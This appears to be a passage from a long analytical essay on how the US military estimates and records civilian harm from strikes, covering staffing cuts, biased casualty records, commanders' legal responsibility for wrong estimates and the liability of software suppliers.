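The Joint Staff hadn't set minimum standards for assessments, such as which questions to answer and which sources to consult. If one command searches social media for reports of deaths and another doesn't, the second may appear to harm fewer civilians only because it checks fewer sources.

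It also hadn't set common confidence levels for identifying a target. Suppose one command accepts an identification at 75% confidence and another requires 95%. For a house with eight people, the expected civilian casualties from misidentification are 2 at the first command's threshold and 0.4 at the second's. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required it only to standardize the terms, not to set the levels.

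### The cuts

In February 2025, according to the inspector general, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the Center or greatly reducing it. In March, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Pentagon was about to make deep cuts to its civilian-harm workforce as part of a wider shift toward "lethality". In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center.

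Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped funding the data platform and the instructors who trained *red teams*, groups that look for mistakes in a staff's plans and target identifications. The committee of senior officials that oversaw the reforms had stopped meeting after December 2024.

*Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (Military.com, June 2025) reported that the Army had folded the Center into its other policy offices. The Center survived, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on the Center's annual report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten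 people to one.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the Pentagon was obeying the law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and said policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general replied that appointing an official isn't enough, since the law also requires that official to oversee matters such as uniform records and shared lessons.

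Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that he was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to carry out its legal duties.

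Wes Bryant, the Center's chief of harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, thinks the inspector general's evaluation plays down the damage. Just Security notes concerns about the office's independence after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general, but finds that many of the evaluation's conclusions match earlier outside research. The staffing figures come from the Center and from Cooper, so they don't depend on the evaluation.

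The lack of people and data matters more for the estimates than the legal dispute does. The Center can exist, as the law requires, and still be unable to compare predictions with results. It may also need more access to operations. A defense official told The Intercept that the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen, and that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. If so, rehiring 31 people would not be enough to get the estimates tested.

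Joint Staff and command officials also told the inspector general that eliminating the staff and funding would increase the risk to US personnel and to mission success. They pointed out that striking the wrong target wastes munitions.

### The claim that Maven gives better protection

According to The Intercept, the Center took advantage of the Maven Smart System's spread through the military to develop a tool that shows commands more about the civilians in an area. An unnamed defense official said the tool provided a "better layer of protection", but this is one official's opinion rather than a published Pentagon finding about Maven. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* relies on The Intercept's account but goes further than it supports, presenting Maven itself as a replacement for the lost staff.

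The Center also built a prototype AI assistant that helps staffs analyze data about civilians. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were right.

Such tools could still prevent harm, because a staff that can check more buildings in the time available may notice a school or a crowded shelter. But the tools work before a strike, and somebody has to find out afterwards how many people it hurt. Without that information, the Pentagon can't test whether the tools make civilians safer.

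### The casualty report on 2025

The Pentagon's annual report attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to US operations in 2025. All of them come from three airstrikes in Yemen:

| Strike | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, April 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, April 17 | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, April 28 | 68 | 47 |

The report's text and table give the two numbers for Saada in opposite order, and only the table's order fits the totals. No one from the units involved visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, because the areas were contested. The units relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources.

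Outside counts for Yemen are higher than the Pentagon's. The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 deaths and 467 injuries, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and Airwars counted reports of at least 224 deaths. The Pentagon's total is about two-thirds of either death toll. The gap may narrow because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026.

The accepted cases aren't typical of the harm others recorded. They average 51 deaths each, whereas the 15 open incidents would average about six if they accounted for all 85 additional deaths in the Yemen Data Project's count. A model trained only on the accepted cases would predict that civilian harm is rare and usually very large.

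As with the militia in Vietnam, the count also depends on whom the Pentagon classes as a civilian. The Intercept reports that US forces killed more than 120 people in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific during 2025, but the Pentagon reports no civilian casualties from those attacks. The Trump administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while The Intercept calls them civilians and cites experts who consider the attacks unlawful killings.

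Old casualty counts can also change. The report adds eight deaths from a ground operation in Iraq in January 2018 and a third death, of a teenage boy, from a strike in Somalia in April 2018. The Somalia count changed after outside groups supplied information and analysts reexamined the video with new methods. A staff that tested its predictions in 2019 would have used the wrong counts for both incidents.

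The report can't be used to test collateral estimates because it doesn't give the casualty estimate for any of the three strikes, the total number of strikes or the cause of the harm. The Saada strike hit a migrant detention center and killed dozens of Ethiopians and no combatants, according to an Amnesty International report that The Intercept cites. The official account doesn't explain whether the military mistook the building for something else or knew what it was and misjudged how many people were inside.

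The war with Iran will appear in next year's report. In May 2026 Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, though Israel also attacked the country and may have caused some of them. Cooper said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools (The Intercept, 2026). His figure is therefore weak evidence of how often US munitions harmed civilians.

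### How missing records bias a model

Suppose 10 of 100 strikes harm civilians, but the military confirms only three of those cases. If engineers treat the other 97 strikes as harmless, their model will learn a rate of 3%:

recorded rate = true rate × share of harmful strikes confirmed = 10% × 30% = 3%.

A model trained on records that undercount civilian harm will look well calibrated if engineers check it against the same kind of records, just as a model trained on exaggerated body counts from Vietnam would. For example, if the model estimates that 3% of strikes harm civilians and the true rate is 10%, a commander who relies on it for 300 strikes will expect nine to harm civilians instead of 30.

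The error is worse when some kinds of harm are easier to confirm than others. Suppose 5% of strikes on vehicles in open country harm civilians, and drones let the military confirm 80% of those cases, so the recorded rate is 4%. If 20% of strikes on city buildings harm civilians but the military confirms only 10% of those cases, because the victims are under rubble, the recorded rate is 2%. The model would rate strikes on buildings as half as dangerous to civilians as strikes on vehicles, when they are four times as dangerous, and planning software that used the model would favor them.

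Cuts to investigations can make strikes look safer. Suppose one in ten strikes harms civilians, and the share of these harmful strikes that the military confirms falls from 30% to 10%. The recorded rate of harmful strikes then falls from 3% to 1%, although the actual rate hasn't changed. If a command introduced a new AI tool in the same year, the tool would appear to have prevented two-thirds of the harm.

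A staff can avoid part of this bias by recording "no harm found" separately from "not assessed". Suppose investigators confirm harm in three of 100 strikes, rule it out in 17 and never examine the other 80. The true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 83%. The rate among the 20 examined strikes is 15%, but investigators mostly examine strikes that somebody has complained about, so this isn't a fair estimate of the rate for all 100.

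Outside records can help estimate how many harmful strikes the military has missed. Suppose the military finds 30 harmful strikes, an outside group finds 50, and 15 appear on both lists. The military has found 15 of the group's 50, or 30%. If the two searched independently, the military's 30 cases are also about 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. But the searches often aren't independent. For example, all 15 of Central Command's open Yemen cases came from nongovernmental organizations. If the military learns of most cases from the outside group, the overlap might be 25, and the same calculation would give a total of only 60.

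Missing records would also weaken a rule that suspends software after a disaster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes suspending a targeting system's use in similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review examines the data and the approval process. The proposal is based on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once its service has failed too often. The rule would force someone to investigate, but it could penalize a command that looks hard for casualties more than one that doesn't. It also wouldn't test calibration, since even a well-calibrated system will sometimes be involved in a disaster.

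### The minimum record

A staff could check its estimates with a short record for each strike:

| When | What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Confidence in the target's identity, as a percentage | Testing identifications separately from collateral estimates |
| Before | Number of civilians expected nearby, and the source | Correcting the population tables |
| Before | Casualty estimate and the chance of any civilian casualty | Comparing the prediction with the result |
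| Before | Weapon, aimpoint and version of any software | Finding out which method made the error |
| After | Harm found, no harm found or not assessed | Keeping unexamined strikes from counting as harmless |
| After | Lowest, likeliest and highest casualty figures, with the date | Preserving doubts and later revisions |
| After | Cause of any error | Deciding what to change |

The chance of any casualty would be new, because collateral damage estimation gives only a number of casualties. With a percentage, the staff could check its predictions using a reliability diagram or a Brier score. The staff would have to lock the first four entries before the strike so that nobody could adjust them to fit the result. Investigators should also judge the harm before they see the prediction.

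Most of the information needed before a strike already passes through planning and targeting software, so saving it should take little extra work. Finding out what happened takes much more, but investigators can examine a random sample instead of every strike. If they sample 300 strikes that analysts expected to harm no civilians, and find no civilian harm, the staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such strikes harm civilians.

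That conclusion assumes that the investigators would have found any harm that occurred. In Yemen or Iran, where they may have only satellite images and public reports, they would miss some of it. The staff could estimate how much they miss by applying the same methods to places where investigators can also visit and interview witnesses.

Investigating the sample also requires enough staff. If one investigator needs two weeks for each strike, a team of ten could examine 300 strikes in 60 weeks, while Central Command's one remaining specialist would need more than 11 years.

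## When commanders and governments answer for a wrong estimate

A commander who kills civilians because an estimate was wrong has usually committed no crime if she honestly believed the estimate and had good reason to. Her superiors may still discipline her and her government may still owe compensation, but US courts rarely hear the victims' claims. Much depends on what she knew, or could have found out, before the attack.

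### Proportionality and precautions

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of *feasible precautions* requires the attacker to take practical steps to reduce that harm, such as verifying the target, choosing another weapon or waiting until people have left. *FM 6-27* (2019), a US Army and Marine Corps handbook on the law of war, gives two extreme examples of proportionality but no formula for the cases in between. A farmer plowing nearby doesn't make it unlawful to strike an ammunition dump, but only an extraordinary advantage could justify endangering thousands of civilians.

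In the coastal battery example, the missile salvo had nine expected civilian deaths. The commander can't tell from that figure alone whether nine deaths are excessive, because she also has to judge what saving the convoy is worth. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that decision-support software may lead officers to treat this judgment as arithmetic. The warning applies more strongly to weighing lives against military advantage than to predicting the harm, because a staff can test a numerical prediction more easily than an officer's intuition.

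The legal comparison can also leave out harm that a good estimate would include. According to *FM 6-27*, an attacker need not count the risk to civilians from the defender's lawful deception, such as jamming. On that reading, if jamming sends a GPS-guided shell into a house, the deaths there might not count toward proportionality, even if the commander could have predicted them.

Lawyers assess proportionality from the information available before the attack. They ask what the attacker "knew, or should have known" about the likely harm, according to Just Security. The actual death toll matters only as evidence of whether the attacker's expectation was reasonable.

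A commander can't follow a rule that depends on facts she has no way of knowing. Suppose two commanders order similar strikes, each with good evidence that no civilians are nearby, and a bus unexpectedly drives past one of the targets. Judging them by results would punish one for bad luck. It would also excuse a commander who fired at a crowded market and happened to miss. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, makes the similar point that a failed plan may still have been the best one available.

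The Just Security article considers precautions the more protective rule in practice, because proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the two are hard to compare. It is easier to establish whether a drone could have checked the building, though that check may not have been feasible if another unit needed the drone more.

### The Rendulic case

The best-known case about a commander's mistaken estimate comes from the Second World War. In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German army retreated from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so his troops removed most of the population and destroyed the housing, roads and ports. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as he expected.

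A US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic of wanton destruction, in a judgment reproduced in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the danger had not existed, but asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" given the conditions at the time. He knew that the Soviet forces had excellent troops, usable land routes and ships that could land soldiers behind him. Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes, and he received a 20-year sentence, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

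The acquittal doesn't protect every sincere belief. Rendulic's fear rested on facts about the enemy, and he had little means of learning more. The international tribunal that tried the main Nazi leaders had also taken a harsher view of the destruction, counting the order for it against Alfred Jodl, Rendulic's superior.

In the same trial, the judges held that a commander who received an incomplete report had to demand another, and that he could not use his failure to read a report as a defense. These generals commanded occupied territory, where their duties were unusually broad, but the reasoning also fits a modern headquarters that has received evidence that its software is unreliable.

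Lawyers now commonly speak of a *reasonable military commander* standard, which Dorsey describes as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions. Under it, a sincere belief isn't enough if a competent officer would have seen that it was unfounded.

### The Pentagon's Law of War Manual

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets out the department's interpretation of these rules for US forces. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, compares the 2016 and 2023 versions. According to the 2016 version, the law did not presume people or objects to be civilian. Under the 2023 version, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

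The manual also requires an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military. It tells commanders to use professional judgment and adds that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Voss concludes that a decision must therefore be both sincere and reasonable, but notes that other lawyers have read the text as setting a purely subjective test or as giving commanders very wide discretion.

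The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from a law-of-war center at West Point, notes that the manual still refers to "available" rather than "reasonably available" information. The longer phrase would make it easier to blame a commander for not obtaining evidence she could have obtained. The duty to take feasible precautions partly makes up for this, since it can require her to look for more information.

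The manual lists factors that bear on how sure a commander must be, such as the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if she is wrong, the danger to her own forces and the value of the attack, but it sets no percentage. An identification made with 85% confidence might therefore be enough to attack a launcher about to fire on her troops, but not a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. Voss thinks that in practice nobody can put numbers on all these factors and that commanders weigh them by experience.

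### When it is reasonable to rely on a model

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation like the one into the Minab school strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That depends partly on what the commander knew about the model's errors.

Suppose a collateral estimate for a night strike is 10 casualties. Analysts have compared similar past estimates with the actual casualties and found three times as many as predicted. A commander who has read their report should expect about 30 casualties and weigh that number against the military advantage. If the report is at her headquarters but she hasn't read it, the reasoning in the Hostages Trial suggests that she is as responsible as if she had. If nobody has made the comparison, she may have no reason to doubt the original estimate.

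Commanders are easier to defend when their military never tests its estimates, because they can say they didn't know about a flaw. CSET recommends that units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, and appoint officers to report them. These records would help prevent errors and also make that defense harder to use when a flaw was already known.

Investigators also have to ask what the commander could have checked. The 2023 manual's examples include observing a target from the air and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. A commander who had a drone overhead and an hour to spare can't defend relying on an old database entry as easily as one whose troops were under fire. The manual allows decisions "at the speed of relevance" when there is no time to check. But a headquarters that chose to approve more targets than its staff could review is partly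 responsible for the lack of time.

A warning matters if it contains specific information. If a commander is about to strike an apartment building, a message that the software has no data from cities gives her a reason to doubt that estimate in particular. A notice on every screen that "AI can make mistakes" gives her no reason to doubt one estimate more than another.

A commander must also respond adequately to a warning. Dorsey points to the danger of anchoring, which means staying too close to an initial estimate. Suppose the software predicts four casualties, and then an observer sees about 20 people enter the building next door. A commander who raises her estimate to six may be sincere, but a competent officer would have raised it much further.

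### Four forms of responsibility

The same mistake can have different consequences depending on who is judging it and what they have to prove.

| Form of responsibility | Required state of mind | Effect of an honest but wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability for one's own attack | Usually intent or knowledge, but negligence for some offenses | Often a defense, unless the offense requires only negligence and the belief was unreasonable |
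| Command responsibility | The commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to act | Usually means there was no crime by a subordinate |
| Administrative discipline | Carelessness can be enough | Little protection if someone skipped a required check |
| State responsibility | No general requirement; it depends on the rule | Disputed if the mistake was reasonable |

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker launches it intentionally, knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. A commander who sees an estimate of 8 civilian casualties when the true expected number is 80 lacks that knowledge, unless she knows that the estimate is wrong.

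The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but it can prosecute its own troops under US military law, which includes offenses based on negligence, such as negligent homicide and some forms of dereliction of duty. A sincere belief doesn't excuse these offenses if a careful person would not have held it. International judges have sometimes ruled that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians.

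Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates that a commander failed to prevent or punish. It rarely applies to a wrong estimate, because a pilot who reasonably believed the estimate has usually committed no crime. Software can't be the guilty subordinate, since it can't commit a crime. The doctrine could apply if a commander did nothing after learning that her officers were knowingly using false estimates to get strikes approved.

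*Command Responsibility* (2021), a law journal article, instead uses the doctrine as a model for controlling autonomous weapons. Under its proposal, those in charge would give their forces information about the weapon, limit the time and area in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. For planning software, that could mean telling officers its error rate, restricting it to conditions like those in its tests, and investigating large errors.

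Administrative discipline is more flexible than criminal prosecution because a superior can reprimand an officer or remove her from command without proving a crime. An analyst who forgot to consult the no-strike list could lose his career even if he sincerely believed that the target was military.

State responsibility applies to the government as a whole, so nobody has to identify a guilty officer. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation, where the case demands it, for violations of the convention's rules. But lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target violates the law, and an injured state often has no court that can hear its claim.

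Iran brought a case against the United States over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. It paid even though the crew had sincerely believed the plane was hostile. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the mistake broke the law.

### The Kunduz hospital

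On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had captured. The military had the hospital on its no-strike list, and the organization had given US forces the hospital's coordinates.

According to the US investigation, the crew had taken off early without a full briefing or the no-strike list. The aircraft moved away to avoid a possible missile threat, and from there its targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew looked nearby for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew relied on the description instead. Headquarters received the hospital's coordinates shortly before the attack but failed to match them to its no-strike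 list.

The investigation found that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that ranged from counseling to removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to strike a hospital. Doctors Without Borders rejected the military's investigation of itself as insufficient and called for an independent one.

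Votel's explanation is narrower than the law, because some tribunals have accepted recklessness, but it shows how much a mistaken belief can protect people from prosecution. Kunduz also shows that asking whether a machine was right isn't enough, because the targeting system gave a wrong location and later a correct one, and the crew had no reliable way to tell which to trust.

### The Kabul drone strike

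On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed it carried explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organization.

The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but Said thought that people under pressure could easily have missed the child.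 In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to discipline anyone.

A prediction about the car affected how people interpreted everything the driver did. Each stop at a house or office seemed to add evidence, but the stops looked suspicious only to someone who already believed the prediction. The strike team had much more time to watch than the crew at Kunduz, yet nobody was punished. Watching for longer doesn't make a belief reasonable if nobody is looking for an innocent explanation. Said recommended that a separate team challenge such assumptions, which is the job of the red teams in the Pentagon's 2022 reforms.

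### Lawsuits and voluntary payments

People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it, a principle called *sovereign immunity*. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits over negligence by federal employees, but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over combat activities in wartime. Both exclusions would apply to a family in Kabul. If the family sued an officer personally over an official act, the government could usually replace him as the defendant, and the exclusions would still apply.

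Courts also avoid judging military decisions that they consider political. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, claiming it was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the intelligence was right, because it considered the decision to launch the attack a political question.

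Another law, the Foreign Claims Act, lets the military pay for some harm overseas, but generally not harm from combat. A family might get compensation if a US Army truck accidentally hit its house, but usually not if a missile hit it in combat.

The military can still make voluntary *condolence payments* to express sympathy without admitting fault, so officials can pay even when they think a strike was lawful. They can also refuse, and the family can't appeal to a court. After Kunduz, the military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. At that rate, payments for all 42 deaths would total $252,000. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon offered Ahmadi's relatives payments and help relocating.

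In 2019 Congress authorized up to $3 million a year in voluntary payments for harm to civilians, but the Pentagon reported making none in 2020. A company that had to compensate everyone its product injured would have a financial reason to find and fix the product's errors. Voluntary payments give the military much less reason to fix its own, because it decides which deaths to acknowledge and how much to pay for each.

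### Who is responsible

Pentagon officials said in 2026 that people, not software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. Lyngaas writes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in a kill chain.

This position makes sense as a rule about authority. A commander can refuse to use a tool, demand another check or call off the attack, so she shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming the tool. But being responsible may have no consequences for her. After the Kabul strike, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said he was fully responsible, and nobody was disciplined. Rendulic gave the order to destroy Finnmark, but the tribunal found him not guilty on that charge.

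Other writers argue that machines create a *responsibility gap*, because it seems unfair to blame anyone for an error nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term in 2004 for harm from learning machines whose behavior neither their makers nor their users can predict. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

The Kunduz and Kabul strikes show that a gap in accountability can arise without machine learning. People made the critical judgments in both cases, and neither led to a prosecution, because criminal law focuses on what each person knew and many people contributed to the errors. Models could widen the gap, because if an analyst, an engineer and a commander each know only some of the facts that would have revealed an error, none of them may have been careless enough to punish.

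The argument is weaker when the error rate is known. Nobody can predict which identifications will be wrong, but a commander who knows that 1% are wrong can expect some mistakes in a large campaign. She accepted those odds, or a superior accepted them for her. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues for setting the trade-off between missed threats and false identifications in advance, because people under stress judge unfamiliar cases badly. If the military recorded who approved that trade-off, it would be easier to find the person responsible for the error rate. An approved error rate wouldn't excuse an officer who saw a child on the screen and let the strike continue.

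The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that blame for an accident may wrongly fall on a human operator who had limited control over the system. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

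Kunduz fits this description only partly. The crew made the final mistake, but investigators also blamed headquarters, and a general was among those punished. Kabul doesn't fit at all, because nobody formally took the blame. Elish's warning may apply better to software that leaves an officer seconds to approve each target. If she can't see the evidence or reject the recommendation without delaying an operation, punishing her alone would spare the people who chose the software and set its pace.

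At Minab, the targeting database was out of date before anyone reviewed the site. Blame for the strike should therefore extend beyond the last person who approved it to whoever failed to correct the database, and each person's share should depend on what they could have checked. Until the Pentagon releases its investigation, outsiders can't tell who had the information and the time to stop the strike.

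## When the software supplier answers for a wrong estimate

People harmed in war can sometimes sue a military supplier even when they can't sue the government. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court made this easier by refusing to protect a contractor in a war zone from a lawsuit over conduct the government had neither ordered nor authorized. A company that designed an overconfident estimator on its own would have a weak defense if an American service member sued it. Foreign civilians would face many more obstacles. No court seems to have ruled on such software, so lawyers must reason from cases about a helicopter, an airliner, a prison and a suicide bomber.

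Most of these suits rely on state law, under which a company may owe damages for negligent design or careless supervision. The company usually argues that federal law *preempts* the claim, meaning it overrides the state law and ends the suit.

### The helicopter hatch

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky. He argued, among other things, that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

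The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out what lawyers call the *government contractor defense*. By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier doesn't have to pay under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

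The justices reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had protected the government from suits over such choices. If juries could make suppliers pay for those choices, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would pay anyway. Requiring the product to match approved specifications ensures that a government officer, not only the supplier, considered the feature. Requiring a warning removes the supplier's incentive to keep quiet about a danger when disclosing it might lose the contract.

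The opinion gives two examples where the defense does not apply. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires. If an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who hadn't noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. His objection is stronger for machine learning, because an officer can tell from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but reading a model's code won't show when its estimates will be overconfident.

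The majority also relied on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor had built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away 95 acres of private land. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for carrying out work the government had the authority to order, as long as the contractor stayed within the government's instructions.

### Suppliers in combat

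The law that allows many negligence suits against the government excludes claims over combat activities in wartime. The exclusion doesn't cover contractors, but lower courts later used it as a reason to protect them too.

The first important case arose after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Relatives of some of the 290 dead sued the United States and 12 defense contractors, according to the trial judge, Tashima. They argued that design defects in Aegis, the ship's computerized air defense system, had helped lead the crew to mistake the airliner for an F-14 fighter. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both the government and the contractors. Judge Reinhardt wrote that in wartime "no duty of reasonable care is owed to those against whom force is directed" by authorized military action. The court therefore never decided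 whether Aegis was defective. The relatives might have lost on that question anyway, since by Kahn and colleagues' account the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

The second case concerned services instead of equipment. Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib sued two companies over abuse there. The companies had supplied interpreters and interrogators to the US military at the prison. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation*, Judge Silberman (2009) ruled for both companies. Under his test, if a contractor was integrated into combat activities and the military kept command authority, federal law preempted any claim that arose from the contractor's part in those activities. Garland (2009) pointed out in his dissent that the prisoners didn't claim the military had authorized or ordered the abuse.

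Even this broad test had a limit that matters for software. Silberman accepted that it wouldn't protect a contractor that promised a result and chose how to achieve it, because the military wouldn't control how the contractor worked.

### Hencely v. Fluor

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked toward the start of a race at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely's fractured skull and brain injuries left him permanently disabled.

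Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company that was responsible for supervising him. The military had a policy of hiring Afghans wherever possible, and it had cleared him although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. Army investigators found that Fluor had let him check out tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Fluor also had to keep him in constant view outside his work site, but on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. The Army concluded that Fluor's complacency and poor supervision were the main contributing factor.

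Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed his suit under Silberman's test, even though they assumed that Fluor had violated the military's instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three on April 22 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that no federal statute or constitutional provision expressly barred the suit. Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the suit challenges. Fluor could have obeyed both its contract and South Carolina law by supervising Nayeb properly, so the two didn't conflict. Thomas accepted for the sake of argument that the government's interest in making combat decisions might preempt some suits, but he wrote that it could do so only where the challenged conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own".

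Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution bars such suits by giving war powers to Congress and the president. Thomas answered with old cases in which courts made officers pay for wartime seizures, one of them a navy captain who had followed unlawful orders in good faith. He added that the Pentagon had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect its immunity to shield them from responsibility for their own actions.

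The majority repeated Boyle's limits on a supplier's protection from suits over equipment. A supplier is generally not protected if the product was a stock model or if the government's specifications did not address the alleged defect.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had joined Silberman's opinion 17 years earlier. Alito argued that war belongs exclusively to the federal government, so state law has no role in it. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. A jury might then have to judge a wartime trade-off between security and winning Afghan support, commanders might have to testify, and the lawyers might demand secret documents. The court might also have to apply Afghan law.

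Alito's concern would apply fully to a suit over a risk estimate, because a jury could hardly decide whether the estimate caused a death without asking why the commander accepted the risk. But his solution would also have protected a company that broke the military's own rules. The ruling allowed Hencely's suit to continue but didn't decide whether Fluor must pay.

### What remains of the earlier cases

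Silberman's test no longer stands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says courts now examine the contractor's specific conduct instead of applying a categorical rule. An interpreter who did exactly what a military officer lawfully ordered would probably still be protected from lawsuits.

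Koohi's future is less certain, because none of the justices mentioned it. The military itself decided to fire at the airliner, which favors the old result. But a defect in Aegis that the Navy neither ordered nor knew about would look more like the supplier's conduct. Koohi also protected suppliers only from claims by people against whom the military directed force, so it never protected them from claims by American crews injured by their products.

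The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could pass a law protecting contractors in combat, as it did for contractors in atomic weapons tests, or restrict their protection further.

### An overconfident loss estimator

In the coastal battery example, the software predicted two deaths among the aircrews because it counted a silent radar as destroyed. No radar crews in its training simulations switched off their equipment to hide. Suppose the commander accepts the estimate, the radar is still working, 11 of her aircrew die, and their families sue the supplier for negligent design. The analysis below is based on decided cases, and a court might disagree with it.

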